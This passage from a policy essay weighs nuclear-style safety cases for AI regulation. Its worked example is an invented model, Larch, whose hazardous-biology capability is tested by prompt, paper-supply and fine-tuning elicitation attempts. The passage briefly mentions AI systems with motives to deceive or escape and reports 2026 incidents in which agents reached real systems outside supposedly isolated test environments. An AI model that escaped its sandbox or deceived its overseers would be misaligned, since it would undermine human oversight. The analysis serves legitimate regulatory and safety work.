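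If it worked, the design would remove the system's motive to deceive or escape. It would not prevent misuse, since a truthful question-answering system could still explain how to make a weapon. Proving the absence of goals would be hard. A developer can show that a program has no internet connection, but a goal might arise inside the model during training without adding any component that an inspector could see. The developer would have to rely on a mathematical argument about what the training rewards, together with tests of whether the system's answers change when they would affect later events.

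A user could build an agent from a non-agentic model with a few lines of code, without changing the model itself. The program would repeatedly ask the model which action would most probably achieve some aim, carry out the answer and report the result back. Gwern Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would have strong economic reasons to do this, because agents are more useful. Any credit for a non-agentic model should therefore also depend on how customers are allowed to connect it to other software.

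### An invented application

In this invented example, a company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for a new model, Larch, which customers use through the company's servers. The company asks to skip outside evaluation of Larch for biological risk, though not for cyberattacks. The company's reference for comparison is Alder, an older model that completed the full assessment. Larch is better than Alder at everything except hazardous biology.

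| Part of the case | What the company submits |
|---|---|
| Feature | No training data on a published list of hazardous biology subjects |
| Worst case | An attacker steals Larch, trains it on the missing material and gives it research papers to read |
| Evidence | An audit of the filter, 300 failed attempts to elicit the capability, and tests of a copy trained on the removed documents |
| Conditions | No web search, biological design tools or fine-tuning by customers; secure servers; new tests before any further training |
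| Grounds for withdrawal | A successful elicitation by anyone, theft of the model, hazardous documents found in the training data, or a broken condition |

The audit matters because no filter is perfect. If the original data contained a million hazardous documents and the filter caught 99 per cent, 10,000 would remain. Auditors could estimate how many hazardous documents got through by having experts read a random sample of those that passed.

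The company's 300 attempts all failed. By the 3/*n* rule, this puts an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the success rate. At a success rate of 1 per cent, which the company's results do not rule out, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of getting the model's help at least once.

The total of 300 also hides a weakness in the mix of methods:

| Method | Failed attempts | Upper bound on success rate |
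|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 200 | 1.5% |
| Prompts with research papers supplied | 80 | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | 20 | 14% |
| All methods together | 300 | 1.0% |

The 1 per cent figure applies to an attacker who chooses methods in the same proportions as the testers. A real attacker would choose the most effective method, so the relevant bound could be as high as 14 per cent. The bounds also assume that the attempts are independent, but 200 rewordings of the same trick are closer to one attempt than to 200. Nor do the bounds cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, just as a reactor safety analysis doesn't cover accidents that nobody listed.

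The company could learn more from the copy it trained on the removed documents. Testing that copy resembles a bounding analysis, because it shows roughly what would happen if the filter failed completely. If even this copy gave an attacker no serious help, the reviewer would hardly need to worry about the filter. If it did help, the whole case would depend on the filter and on the company's ability to keep the model secure. The test creates the capability the company wants to avoid, so the company would have to guard the copy closely and delete it afterwards.

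Larch might also fail the code's comparison with Alder, even though it scores lower on biology. A developer must consider every known difference that could materially raise the risk, and Larch reasons better than Alder. *Deep Ignorance* showed that a filtered model can use information in its prompt, so an attacker who supplies research papers might get more help from Larch than from Alder. The 80 attempts with papers are the most relevant evidence, but a careful reviewer would ask for many more attempts.

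Reviewers need to check the conditions in the finished system as well as on paper. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems outside their test environments, although their developers had believed they were isolated. A reviewer should therefore try to reach the web from the running system before accepting that Larch has no web access, just as NuScale's owner must check earthquake resistance in the finished plant before loading fuel.

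On this evidence, a regulator should probably refuse the relief for Larch's first release and offer it for later versions that keep the same filter and conditions. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, so the relief would save the company about a month of outside testing for one risk. That is a small gain compared with the harm if the filter does not work. Once outside experts have tested the feature, repeating the full test for every minor update would add much less than the first test did.

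The regulator should also set a faster timetable for withdrawal than the code, which allows six months when a reference model loses its status. If someone publishes a working method for eliciting the capability, attackers can use it the same day. The regulator could require the company to restrict biology questions immediately and complete the skipped tests before lifting the restriction.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

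Kairos could calculate a bounding dose for Hermes because a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material. AI has no counterpart to this source term. The information a model can provide does not run out with use, anyone with a copy can make more copies, and the harm depends on what people do with the answers. The EU code allows developers to describe a risk simply as "moderate" or "critical", which suits the state of the science but leaves reviewers without a calculation they can repeat.

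Adversaries make the difference larger because they deliberately try whatever the developer did not test, whereas a valve fails by accident. The closest equivalent in nuclear regulation is sabotage, which the NRC handles with the design basis threat instead of a frequency. Similarly, the EU code requires testers to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. A regulator could be more precise by specifying the attacker's budget, expertise and access. It would need to revise the standard frequently, since fine-tuning gets cheaper and attackers can use other people's models to supply what a filtered model lacks.

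AI systems also change faster than reactors. NuScale's increase in power took years and needed a second review, whereas a developer can give a model a new tool in an afternoon. The code lists further training, new tools and more computing power during use as possible reasons to update the safety report. A developer who deliberately makes such a change must complete a full reassessment before releasing the new version if the change undermines the safety justification. This rule is sensible for changes the developer controls, but it works poorly for a model that anyone can download, because users can alter their copies and the regulator cannot withdraw them.

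Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, object to how AI companies use the language of safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they point out that nuclear risk analysis helped establish levels of risk that society accepts. AI has no agreed levels, and they accuse AI companies and safety organisations of setting their own with poorly defined substitutes for established methods. The objection applies to the Larch case, because even with a perfect measurement of Larch's success rate, the regulator would not know what rate is acceptable.

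Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) acknowledge part of this problem in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommend that companies define acceptable levels of risk but base most decisions on a model's capabilities, because current risk estimates are too unreliable to decide on directly. Defenders of the nuclear comparison can add that the NRC also worked without good numbers for a long time. The task force that chose the 10-mile emergency zone judged its safety margins qualitatively. This precedent is a fair reply to the demand for precise figures, although the task force at least knew how much radioactive material each reactor contained. The precedent does not answer the complaint about who sets the threshold, because a public regulator made the 10-mile zone binding.

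AI Now has also questioned whether nuclear regulation is still a good model. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argued that governments were weakening nuclear safety rules to supply AI data centres with electricity faster. An AI regulator that copied the newest licensing routes would adopt rules whose results nobody has seen yet. The older reviews of NuScale and Hermes are a safer guide, because the public can read the staff's doubts and the conditions they attached.

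Some people in the industry prefer other comparisons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the best analogy was "to cars, airplanes, or drugs", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He favoured a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and the power to block or reverse a release. Drug regulation may be the better guide for inherent safety features in AI. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses based on trials, without a complete theory of how it works. They keep collecting reports of harm after it goes on sale and can withdraw it, which is harder with a model once people have downloaded it.
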